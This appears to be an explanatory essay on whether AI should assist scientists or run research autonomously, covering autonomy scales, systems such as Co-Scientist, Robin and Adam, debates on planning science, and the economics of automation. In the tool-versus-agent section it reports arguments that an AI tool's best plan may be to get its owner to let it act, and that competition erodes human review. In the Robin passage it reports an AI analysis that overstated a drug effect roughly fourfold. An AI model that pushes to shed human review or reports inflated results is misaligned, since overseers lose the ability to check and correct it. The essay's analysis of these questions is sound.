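# Human-led or autonomous: how AI should take part in scientific discovery, and who decides

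## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help scientists with their research, for example by searching the literature or suggesting experiments, or they can build systems that do the research in the scientists' place, from choosing a problem to drawing the final conclusion. AI companies, scientists, economists and governments disagree about which would lead to a better future, whether anyone can still choose between them, and who has the right to choose.

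A single document can contain both ambitions. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a plan, *Built for broad benefit*, in which they wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The plan also lists an automated AI researcher, a system that would take over more and more of the research process, as the first of the company's three main goals. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because the plan has the system working with human researchers and remaining steerable, but they leave open how much of the research people would still do, and which part.

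By December 2026 this was a practical matter, because AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics with little human help. Many of them worked as AI agents, meaning that they used tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Laboratory science was moving in the same direction, but more slowly. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) described a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that forms hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results with minimal human intervention. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributed the difference in pace to testing, because a computer can often check a proposed mathematical solution immediately and at almost no cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

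### Value, fact and authority

People who argue about the future of research often conflate three questions. The question of value is whether science is better, for those who do it and those who live with its results, when people direct it or when machines do. The question of fact, which concerns technology and markets, is whether anyone can steer AI development toward one arrangement, or whether competition will produce the other regardless of what people prefer. The question of authority is who has the right to steer it, if anyone can.

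The OpenAI plan touches on all of them. Altman and Pachocki call full automation unfulfilling and dangerous, which is a value judgment. They describe the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape", which bears on the question of fact. They also take a position on authority, saying that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, rather than the leading companies alone. Each of these claims needs its own support, because showing that full automation would be unfulfilling, for example, doesn't show that anyone can prevent it.

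A scientist may be convinced that research is better when people lead it and still expect rival companies and states to automate it regardless. She could then regret the change and perhaps prepare for it, but her preference would not help her stop it. The strong form of her expectation is technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course that human choices cannot much alter. Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026), which opens an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, takes the opposite view and treats the future of discovery as a question "of design" rather than prediction. As a senior executive at Google, Manyika is one of the designers. A reader who accepts his view must still decide which design to prefer. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two of the researchers whose views Manyika surveys, make proposals that presuppose developers have a choice, but they recommend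 different designs. Bengio wants AI that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals in it, because he considers it risky to give AI such goals until developers can make them match human ones. Sutton wants general learning methods that discover science on their own, because he thinks researchers who build existing human knowledge into AI hold back its long-term progress.

Authority here means the right to decide on behalf of everyone else. Even if human-led research is better and a particular company could bring it about, the company's power over the trajectory of AI (which kinds of system get built, in what order and how fast) does not give it that authority. Patients waiting for a treatment have a stake in the decision, and so do scientists whose working lives it would change. An elected government arguably has a better claim than a company does, though it may still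 choose badly.

The three questions partly depend on each other. There is no point in asking who has the right to alter the course of development if nobody can. The question of fact also has different answers for different actors. One company that holds back may lose ground to its competitors, while several governments acting together might slow all of them. This is roughly the reasoning behind Altman and Pachocki's call for an international organisation that could, when necessary, slow the development of the most advanced systems.

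### Who does the work and who directs it

Augmentation means using AI so that a person stays involved in the work but does more of it or does it better. Substitution, also called automation, means using AI to do work in place of a person. Both terms apply to particular tasks, such as reading papers, writing code or measuring cell growth.

Two other terms describe who directs the research as a whole. In human-led collaboration, people choose the questions and judge the results, however much of the work AI does. In autonomous discovery, AI chooses the questions, does the work and judges the results, with little or no human involvement.

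Substitution and autonomous discovery are different, and treating them as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how researchers used AI to identify a protein as a target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease with high mortality, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. They went from target to preclinical candidate in roughly 18 months and afterwards tested the molecule's safety in a trial with 78 healthy participants. Software substituted for biologists and chemists in much of this work. But the researchers present the target and the molecule as things they found with a method, and nothing in their account suggests that the software chose the disease or decided to begin a trial.

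The names for the systems follow the same division. An AI co-scientist proposes, criticises or tests ideas for a human researcher who stays in charge, while an AI scientist is meant to carry out the whole research cycle by itself. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term AI scientist for systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and revise their hypotheses. A language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily meet this definition, nor does a model that makes valuable predictions about a problem people have defined for it.

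### Degrees and stages of autonomy

Few real systems are at either extreme. King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI performs only the calculations and searches that people explicitly request. At level 1 it carries out one bounded task, and at level 2 it links several tasks while people intervene repeatedly. A level 3 system selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates its model, but people fix the question and the range of experiments. A level 4 system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain, while people set the goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. Only a level 5 system identifies important problems for itself and carries out the discovery without human intervention.

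Other scales use the same numbers differently, so a claim of "level 4" means little unless the scale is named. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), level 4 is the top of the scale and means research by AI alone. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), it means only that a system feeds its results back into its next step.

A single number also doesn't show how much autonomy varies within one project. Research can be divided into five stages: choosing the question, designing the test, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding what to do with it. A system may handle one stage alone and need close direction at another. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, rates the autonomy of the AI agents that helped to build the model. The agents worked independently within objectives set by people when running experiments and handling deployment, but were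 rated about two levels lower for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. The developers were rating their own project, but the pattern fits the broader findings of *Autonomous Research Agents*. Of the 24 systems that survey compares, 21 have at least one disclosed point at which a person steps in. The survey distinguishes automating research tasks from automating scientific judgment, and a system can do much of the research work while people still make the judgments.

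Autonomy is also separate from ability. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work, and that people may keep a highly capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. This matters for the question of fact, because greater capability makes autonomous discovery possible, but somebody still has to remove the supervision. A higher level also doesn't mean a better arrangement. *AutoResearch AI* says explicitly that its levels describe how people and AI divide control and responsibility, and do not rank what is desirable.

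### One drug search, run three ways

A research team might be looking for a drug against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. The team could use AI as an instrument, a co-scientist or an autonomous scientist.

| Stage | AI as an instrument | AI as a co-scientist | AI as an autonomous scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The team picks the disease and the protein to attack | The team picks the disease and sets constraints; the system proposes drugs and gives reasons | The system picks the mechanism to attack, and at the extreme the disease |
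| Designing the test | The team | The system suggests experiments; the team picks the drugs and the cells | The system |
| Running it | The team, with its machines | The team, with its machines | Robots that the system controls |
| Interpreting the result | The team, using statistical software | The team, with the system's analysis as advice | The system, which revises its hypotheses |
| Deciding what to do with it | The team | The team, perhaps on the system's suggestion | The system, up to the point where the law requires a person |

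With AI as an instrument, the team might have a model rank thousands of compounds by how well each should bind to the chosen protein. People make every decision in that column. The model still has influence, because a compound it ranks near the bottom will probably never reach the laboratory.

The co-scientist column follows a real case. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used a Google system of several AI agents that generate, debate and rank hypotheses. The researchers restricted it to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. For leukaemia, they gave its 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who chose five for testing. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and two had little or no effect. In another round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this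 leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts still chose which three proposals to test. One of these, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the non-leukaemia comparison cells, though it was much weaker against some other leukaemia lines. Gottweis and colleagues warn that a drug that works in cell cultures may not work in patients.

The nearest precedents for the autonomous column come from other problems. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their system only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, chose to focus on helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, suggested a laboratory test for this and listed 30 existing drugs to try. People ran the experiments and replaced the test material Robin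 had suggested with fluorescent beads, which were easier to obtain. Their work was largely manual, although they had also named the disease and would decide when a candidate was good enough to stop.

Robin also shows why the interpretation stage matters. Its analysis of the second round of experiments found that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Robin's figure was more than four times as large, and the discrepancy came to light only because people had also done the analysis.

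In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues found no verified case, in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, of an AI agent making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment entirely on its own. The Chalmers system, announced that September, came closer, because robots did much of the physical work and the results shaped the system's later questions. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, it produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about yeast, and researchers selected those involving five amino acids. People also did some of the handling and set the boundaries of the research. The system probably belongs at level 3 on King's scale, or between 3 and 4.

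To answer for an error is to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. When AI is an instrument, the team answers for errors, since it chose the model and could have checked the model's ranking against other evidence. When AI is a co-scientist, the team still answers for them, but less easily. The oncologists in the Google study can answer for the five drugs they picked out of 30, but they can hardly answer for missing a good drug that the system ranked thirty-first, because they never saw it.

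When an autonomous AI scientist makes a bad decision, there may be no person who made it. The people who built the system, those who set its goals and limits, and the institution that let it run can each plausibly blame the others. King proposes that every scientific claim should carry a machine-readable record of the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, with human and machine contributions recorded separately. Such a record would help to locate the error, but people would still have to agree, before the system starts work, on who owes an explanation to a patient harmed by an error.

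In all three versions, people still decide whether a drug goes on sale, even if an AI system controls every stage of the laboratory search. Under *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (European Medicines Agency, 2026), the use of AI has to reinforce the existing requirements, which allow regulators to authorise a drug only if its quality, efficacy and safety have been demonstrated and its benefits outweigh its risks.

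## 1945 to 2016: aids to thought, discovery machines and the planning of science

Scientists and engineers stated most of the positions in this dispute decades before anyone could build the systems. The first proposals were for machines that would aid thought. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated American military research during the Second World War, complained in *The Atlantic* that scientists were producing more findings than they could read. He imagined a desk, the memex, that would store a researcher's books and papers on microfilm. The researcher could link any two of them and retrace the links later. Bush thought machines could take over repetitive thought but saw no mechanical substitute for mature thought. Ubadah's *As we may think again* interprets the memex as a way to extend the scientist's mind rather than replace it, and describes today's AI "co-pilots" as its most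 direct descendants.

### A partnership for the time being

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, gave the fullest early account of partnership between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he supported the idea with an informal study of his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted, with some embarrassment,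 that he had chosen problems largely according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider's log of his own habits is weak evidence about science in general, and he hoped he was not typical. But his proposal assumes only that much of the preparation for thinking is mechanical. In the partnership he described, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data and do the routine work between decisions. This is human-led collaboration, even if the computer does most of the work.

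Licklider contrasted it with large control systems he had seen, where engineers had tried to automate everything and kept human operators for whatever they had failed to automate. Such operators were there "more to help than to be helped". The people who did the laboratory work for Robin, the system that proposed treatments for macular degeneration, were partly in that position, although they also checked its analysis.

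Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He wrote that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually, after "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. A study group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would be doing much thinking of military significance by 1980. He calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

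The Air Force estimate was far too early. AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics with little human help only around 2026. Licklider was more accurate about computer networks. He pictured a network of shared "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years, and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, linked its first computers in 1969.

Licklider gave people the leading role because of how their abilities compared with those of computers. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate but followed fixed programs, while people were slow and flexible. Even the human monopoly on setting goals would hold, he wrote, "at least in the early years". If a machine can one day form better hypotheses than any scientist, his argument gives no reason to keep the scientist in charge. That would require another argument, perhaps about what science is for or who should hold power over it.

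Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, was more interested in what would happen to the person. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as an increase in someone's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. This included finding solutions faster and gaining a useful understanding of things that were previously too complex to understand. His example was an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sets the building into a hillside, moves it about five feet and chooses the fixtures. The clerk redraws the view each time, and calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect ends up with a better building and a record of the reasoning behind it, which a builder or client can explore.

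Engelbart saw the computer as only one part of the system to improve. He listed four means by which a culture extends people's abilities: artifacts, language, methods and training. A powerful machine might therefore achieve little if its user had no new methods and no practice. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to achieve the next. He proposed to start by making computer programmers more effective.

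Much of the equipment Engelbart had in mind became ordinary. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing at a distance. He also expected gains in intellectual effectiveness comparable with the gains in travel since horseback and sailboat days. That expectation is much harder to assess because there is no agreed way to measure such gains.

### Programs that make discoveries

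Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, held that discovery is a form of problem solving and that a computer could do it. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late. When the prediction about theorems came true depends on what counts as important, but the results of 2026 meet any reasonable standard.

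DENDRAL, developed at Stanford University, was the first program to perform at expert level in a scientific specialism, and King traces the automation of discovery back to it. It worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements by combining chemists' rules with a systematic search. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples.

Simon, Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow then tried to automate the discovery of scientific laws. Their series of programs, named BACON after the philosopher Francis Bacon, rediscovered laws including Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit it.

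The program starts with a table of two quantities, distance and period, and applies three rules. If a quantity has the same value in every row, the program reports a law. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. The program adds each result to the table as a new column and can apply the rules to it again. With modern figures for four planets, the search produces these columns.

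| Planet | Distance, D (Earth = 1) | Period, P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides them and gets D/P. This is not constant but falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. That is not constant either, but it rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets D³/P². This is constant, within a small tolerance for measurement error, and the program reports that the cube of a planet's distance is proportional to the square of its period.

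In King's view, BACON was important because it showed that part of what looks like scientific creativity consists of explicit operations a machine can perform, not because it rediscovered known laws. Simon looked for the same operations in people. In 1990 he and Yulin Qin reported giving 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers were. Four of them found Kepler's law.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that such tests leave out the hard part of the work. Kepler spent years studying astronomical observations and theories before he had two columns of data worth comparing, whereas BACON's programmers gave it exactly the columns that mattered. Simon's result still holds under this objection, but it shows less, because the program automated only the last stage of a discovery after people had completed the earlier ones. King says a related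 problem is still unsolved, that of how a machine can invent concepts its designers did not specify.

BACON also depended on other people's data. A machine that could run experiments could choose which data to collect, and King and his colleagues described one, the "robot scientist" Adam, which they had built, in *Science* in 2009. Biologists knew of some chemical reactions in baker's yeast without knowing which genes encode the enzymes that catalyze them, and Adam's task was to find those genes.

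Adam's software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism. For a given enzyme, it looked up genes that encode similar enzymes in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for genes resembling them. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. The software then deduced that, if the hypothesis was right, a yeast strain without the gene should grow differently from normal yeast when given particular nutrients. Adam's robots took the strain from a freezer, grew it with and without those nutrients and measured the growth. The software compared the growth curves statistically and used the result to revise its hypotheses and choose further experiments, closing the loop. Technicians only had to restock supplies and remove waste.

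Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. The growth data supported 12 hypotheses with no previous evidence, each with a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Among 20 hypotheses, about one such result would be expected by chance. The researchers also tested some of Adam's conclusions by hand in the laboratory and confirmed that three genes encode an enzyme yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. However, their literature search found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open questions because its database was incomplete.

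King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. The claim is fair if autonomy means carrying out the cycle from hypothesis to result and does not require choosing the question. People chose the organism, the type of question and the form of every hypothesis, which puts Adam at about level 3 on King's own scale. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams argued in *Science* that year that machines of this kind could at most do "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework, and could not replace the framework. That was certainly true of Adam, since nothing in its design allowed it to question the idea that genes encode enzymes. Most research by people also stays within an accepted framework, so the objection bears more on whether machines can make the greatest discoveries than on whether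 they can do ordinary scientific work.

King's group then built Eve, which screened compounds for possible drugs. Adam chose experiments to decide between explicit hypotheses, while Eve relied more on earlier measurements to predict which compounds to try next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, in which machines choose and run experiments within a fixed domain.

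### Planning science or leaving it alone

None of these projects settled who should decide what science works on, which British scientists had been arguing about since the 1930s. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, thought society should direct research towards human needs. In his essay *The Social Function of Science*, which he followed with a book of the same name, Bernal (1938) pointed out that starvation, disease, slavery and war persisted although people had the technical means to end most of them. He blamed outdated political and economic systems. For evils that still seemed to have no remedy, such as some diseases, he wanted a well-funded scientific effort to find and remove their causes.

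Bernal's best argument was that when scientists refuse to think about the purpose of science, other forces direct it, and scientists unaware of their social role become helpless tools of those forces. He did not want to run laboratories by command. He wrote that scientists work together willingly and that "not orders, but advice" determines what they do. His weak point was authority, because he expected science itself to determine which of people's desires were real and which were fantastic, and many of those people might not want to give it that power.

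Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, thought the aim of such guidance was impossible. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) defended the independence of scientists by comparing them to a group of helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If an organiser divides the pieces among the helpers and each works alone, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving every helper a full copy of the puzzle is little better, since the group will finish hardly any sooner than its fastest member would alone. The helpers do far better working on one puzzle in sight of one another, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible and each can take the step they are best placed to take. If an organiser directed every move, the group could use only what that one person noticed.

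In Polanyi's account, scientists do the same thing through publication. Each reads what others have found and picks a problem suited to his or her abilities. Each can judge only a small part of science, including neighbouring fields, but these judgments overlap and so maintain common standards from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi compared the process to a market in which published results play the role of prices.

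Polanyi's second argument was that scientists cannot foresee the uses of their discoveries. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. If two such people could not see the application then, Einstein could hardly have aimed at it 40 years earlier. Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it".

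Polanyi also described an attempt to plan science. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The society eventually recommended, among other things, a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi held a chair in chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there mentioned the recommendation to him. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science, though it is better evidence that universities ignore lists that come without money or powers.

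The jigsaw analogy also has limits, some of which Polanyi acknowledged. He accepted that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress original work, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. He agreed that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, and he set aside the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. A jigsaw also has one correct picture, and success is measured only by how soon the helpers finish it, whereas Bernal was asking which puzzles deserve their time. Polanyi's reply, that nobody can predict the benefits, is persuasive for a theory 40 years away from any use but much less so for work close to an application. The American government, for example, organised thousands of people to build a nuclear bomb and had one less than seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938.

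These limits matter for AI because companies develop much of it in the kind of industrial laboratory that Polanyi left out. His account also depends on scientists seeing one another's work, which they cannot do when a company keeps its strongest systems and their results to itself.

Neither Polanyi nor Bernal clearly won the argument. Polanyi reported in 1962 that the movements for guiding British science had petered out. But Bernal's 1939 book had described in detail the administrative techniques for putting science to use, and most industrialised countries were adopting them by the mid-1950s, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Bernal had assumed that only a socialist government would do so. The philosopher Philip Kitcher later looked for a middle course, in which well-informed citizens would help set science's priorities.

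### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge considered how to steer the technologies that come out of science, rather than science itself. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies, businesses and habits have developed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

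Collingridge's example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars. The commissioners could see the dust but had no way to foresee the effects of mass car ownership. By the time those effects were clear, people had built suburbs and workplaces that they could reach only by car.

Like Polanyi, Collingridge started from the difficulty of prediction, but he drew a different conclusion. Since decision-makers will make mistakes, they should prefer choices whose errors they can discover soon and correct easily. Applied to research, this would favour a laboratory that uses AI but keeps people able to repeat the analysis over one that has dismissed its analysts. Staying flexible usually means keeping alternatives that seem wasteful while everything is going well. The advice also helps only those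 who are able to choose, and a firm under pressure from competitors may see the dilemma and still take the option that is hard to reverse.

### Tool AI and agent AI

That pressure became central to an exchange about AI that began in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned that a very powerful AI might pursue goals disastrous for people. The institute expected such an AI to act on the world to achieve some goal, and wanted to make sure that goal was good. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) asked why the AI should act at all.

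Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He called this kind of software a tool, as distinct from an agent. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then presents the calculation to a person, with the likely consequences and alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate calculating from acting, so he thought they could build a very capable AI and leave out the instruction to act. He regarded this as the natural default because practically all existing software could run as a tool, though he was not highly confident that every form of intelligence could be divided this way.

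Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a route on a map is easy to inspect, but a plan for a complicated real-world problem may have consequences that the person approving it cannot foresee. Another short reply, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool asked for the best way to reach a goal should make good use of all its owner's resources, including the AI itself. Its best plan may therefore be for the owner to let it act.

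Karnofsky had anticipated a more ordinary objection, that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent for that reason would also ignore safety theory, so security measures were needed to stop such people. This answer is reasonable for one reckless programmer, but less convincing for a whole industry in which each company adds a little autonomy because its customers find the product more useful that way.

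Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes under a pseudonym, made the competitive objection in full in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He accepted that people could build tools but argued that they would have strong reasons to turn them into agents, because agents perform better. Part of the advantage is speed, since a trading program that waits for a person to approve every order will lose to one that doesn't. Agents can also learn more, because they can choose which data to collect, try something, observe the result and decide where further computation is worthwhile, whereas a tool has only what people give it. Adam is a small example, since it gained from choosing its own next experiment. Others later extended this reasoning to claim that the full automation of work is inevitable.

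Karnofsky had suggested one way a tool could become an agent. Over time, people might give it more freedom to collect data, dropping particular steps of human review once experience showed that the steps worked as intended. Each decision could be sensible, and enough of them would produce an agent.

Karnofsky's own confidence weakened in the meantime, as he described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had helped to set up. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the dangers, and that the distinction between tools and agents was likely to be one of them. After getting to know the field better, he no longer believed they had such reasons.

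Branwen was right about what companies would build. By 2026 the leading developers were selling AI agents that write software and carry out research tasks over many steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote about the dangers of AI, says that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. Karnofsky's technical point still partly holds. A language model produces text, and other software turns that text into actions, so a developer can still put a person between the model and the action. Google's researchers did this when they had oncologists choose which of the leukaemia drugs their system suggested should be tested.

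How much that person slows a project depends on how long the other steps take. An afternoon spent reviewing the next experiment adds little delay when a laboratory test takes weeks. But if a computer can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, the review may be the longest step, so there is more pressure to remove the reviewer.

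## 2018 to 2022: the economic case that automation is a choice

Branwen expected AI agents to replace tools because agents perform better and customers buy what performs better. Several economists were less confident that customers do this. They argued that firms sometimes automate work that people could do with fewer resources, and that developers neglect inventions that would make people more useful. If they are right, the extent of automation depends partly on taxes, research habits and the balance of power at work, all of which people can change.

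### Tasks, machines and wages

Much of the argument rests on a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018 as *The Race between Man and Machine*. Output in the model comes from many separate tasks, and either labour or capital (which includes software) performs each one. Some tasks are beyond any existing machine. For the rest, a firm compares the cost per unit of output. If a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* units in that time, each unit costs *w*/*a*. If a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *b* units, each costs *r*/*b*. The firm automates the task when

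*r*/*b* < *w*/*a*.

A technician who earns $30 an hour and prepares 10 samples in that time costs $3 a sample. A robot that costs $50 an hour and prepares 20 costs $2.50 a sample, so the laboratory buys the robot. A rise in wages can also make a robot the cheaper option, without any new invention.

Automation affects workers in two opposite ways. Through the displacement effect, they perform fewer tasks and receive a smaller share of income. Through the productivity effect, cheaper production makes the economy richer, and some of the extra spending goes on tasks that people still do.

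Suppose an economy spends equally on ten tasks and workers do eight of them, so they receive 80 out of a total income of 100. Firms then automate one more task, which reduces workers' share to 70%. Workers as a group lose income unless total income grows to about 114, when their share would again be worth 80. If a machine does the task for 5% less than the workers did, it saves 5% of one tenth of the economy's costs, or 0.5%. Total income rises to roughly 100.5, and workers receive about 70.4.

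Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" when it is good enough to replace workers but saves too little to make up for the lost jobs. A typical example is a telephone menu that replaces a receptionist but barely reduces the company's costs. In their model, a mediocre machine can hurt wages more than an excellent one, provided there is still plenty of work for people to do.

Workers can also gain when technology creates tasks in which they have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and find that it always raises the demand for labour and labour's share of income. If workers take on a new, eleventh task in the example, they do eight of the 11 tasks, and their share recovers from 70% to about 73%. They infer from American industry data that, over the previous three decades, displacement had accelerated,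 especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. They did not observe the tasks directly, so the result depends on their model being roughly right.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a speciality that did not exist in 1940. But the new work did not always go to the people who had lost their jobs to automation. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education.

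The model is relevant to the question of fact because the inventors in it respond to profit. They can work on automating existing tasks or on creating new ones, and a change in the relative returns changes what they invent.

### When prices mislead

None of this shows that firms automate too much. If prices reflected true costs, the firm's cheapest method would also use the fewest resources, and a government could use the gains to compensate those who lost out. The economists therefore have to explain why prices differ from true costs, and taxes are the clearest reason. Suppose a firm can use either a worker or a machine for the same job.

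| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | 100 | 110 |
| Tax rate | 25% | 5% |
| Tax | 25 | 5.50 |
| Cost to the firm | 125 | 115.50 |

The firm saves 9.50 by automating, but the treasury loses 19.50 because it collects 5.50 instead of 25. Together they are 10 worse off, which is the value of the extra resources the machine uses. If the two tax rates were equal, at any level, the firm would keep the worker. At these rates it will buy any machine that costs less than about 119 before tax, even though buying one that costs more than 100 wastes resources.

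The example assumes that 100 is what the worker could produce elsewhere. If she would otherwise be unemployed, the waste is greater. But a machine that costs 90 would replace the worker even under equal taxes, and the calculation gives no reason to object to it. Supporters of the argument don't always stress this limit.

The rates in the example are close to real ones. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%.

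Wages can distort a firm's choice in the same way. Suppose a worker earns 120 because the firm depends on what she knows, although she could earn only 100 elsewhere. Replacing her with a machine that costs 110 saves the firm 10, but the machine again uses 10 more in resources than she does. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks. Managers may even accept lower total output if the owners' share of it grows.

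### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) extended the argument from firms to the people who build AI. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks this ideal has led researchers to focus on "human-like" AI, which reproduces what people can already do, at the expense of AI that would let people do new things.

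His main concern is bargaining power. An employee whose knowledge the company cannot do without can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions. Much of that knowledge stays in her head, because no contract can transfer it. Once software contains it, the company can own it, copy it and combine it with everyone else's. Employees then lose leverage at work and eventually in politics, since concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. The trap is a stable state in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

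Brynjolfsson accepts that a society could in principle automate everything and share the proceeds, but he argues that the recipients would depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the machines and would have no labor to withhold if the payments stopped. He compares the promise to share the proceeds with economists' promise that the winners from free trade would compensate the losers. The winners gained power and did not keep that promise. The comparison shows that such promises can fail, but not that they must. Retired people have no labor to withhold either, yet in many countries they have kept their pensions because they vote. People would be trapped in this dependence only if economic power overrode their votes, which Brynjolfsson fears but does not demonstrate.

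He also argues that augmentation creates more value. In one thought experiment, the mythical inventor Daedalus builds machines that do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to burning incense for the sick. The Greeks get unlimited leisure and free clay pots, but their health and living standards stay far below modern ones because nobody has invented anything new.

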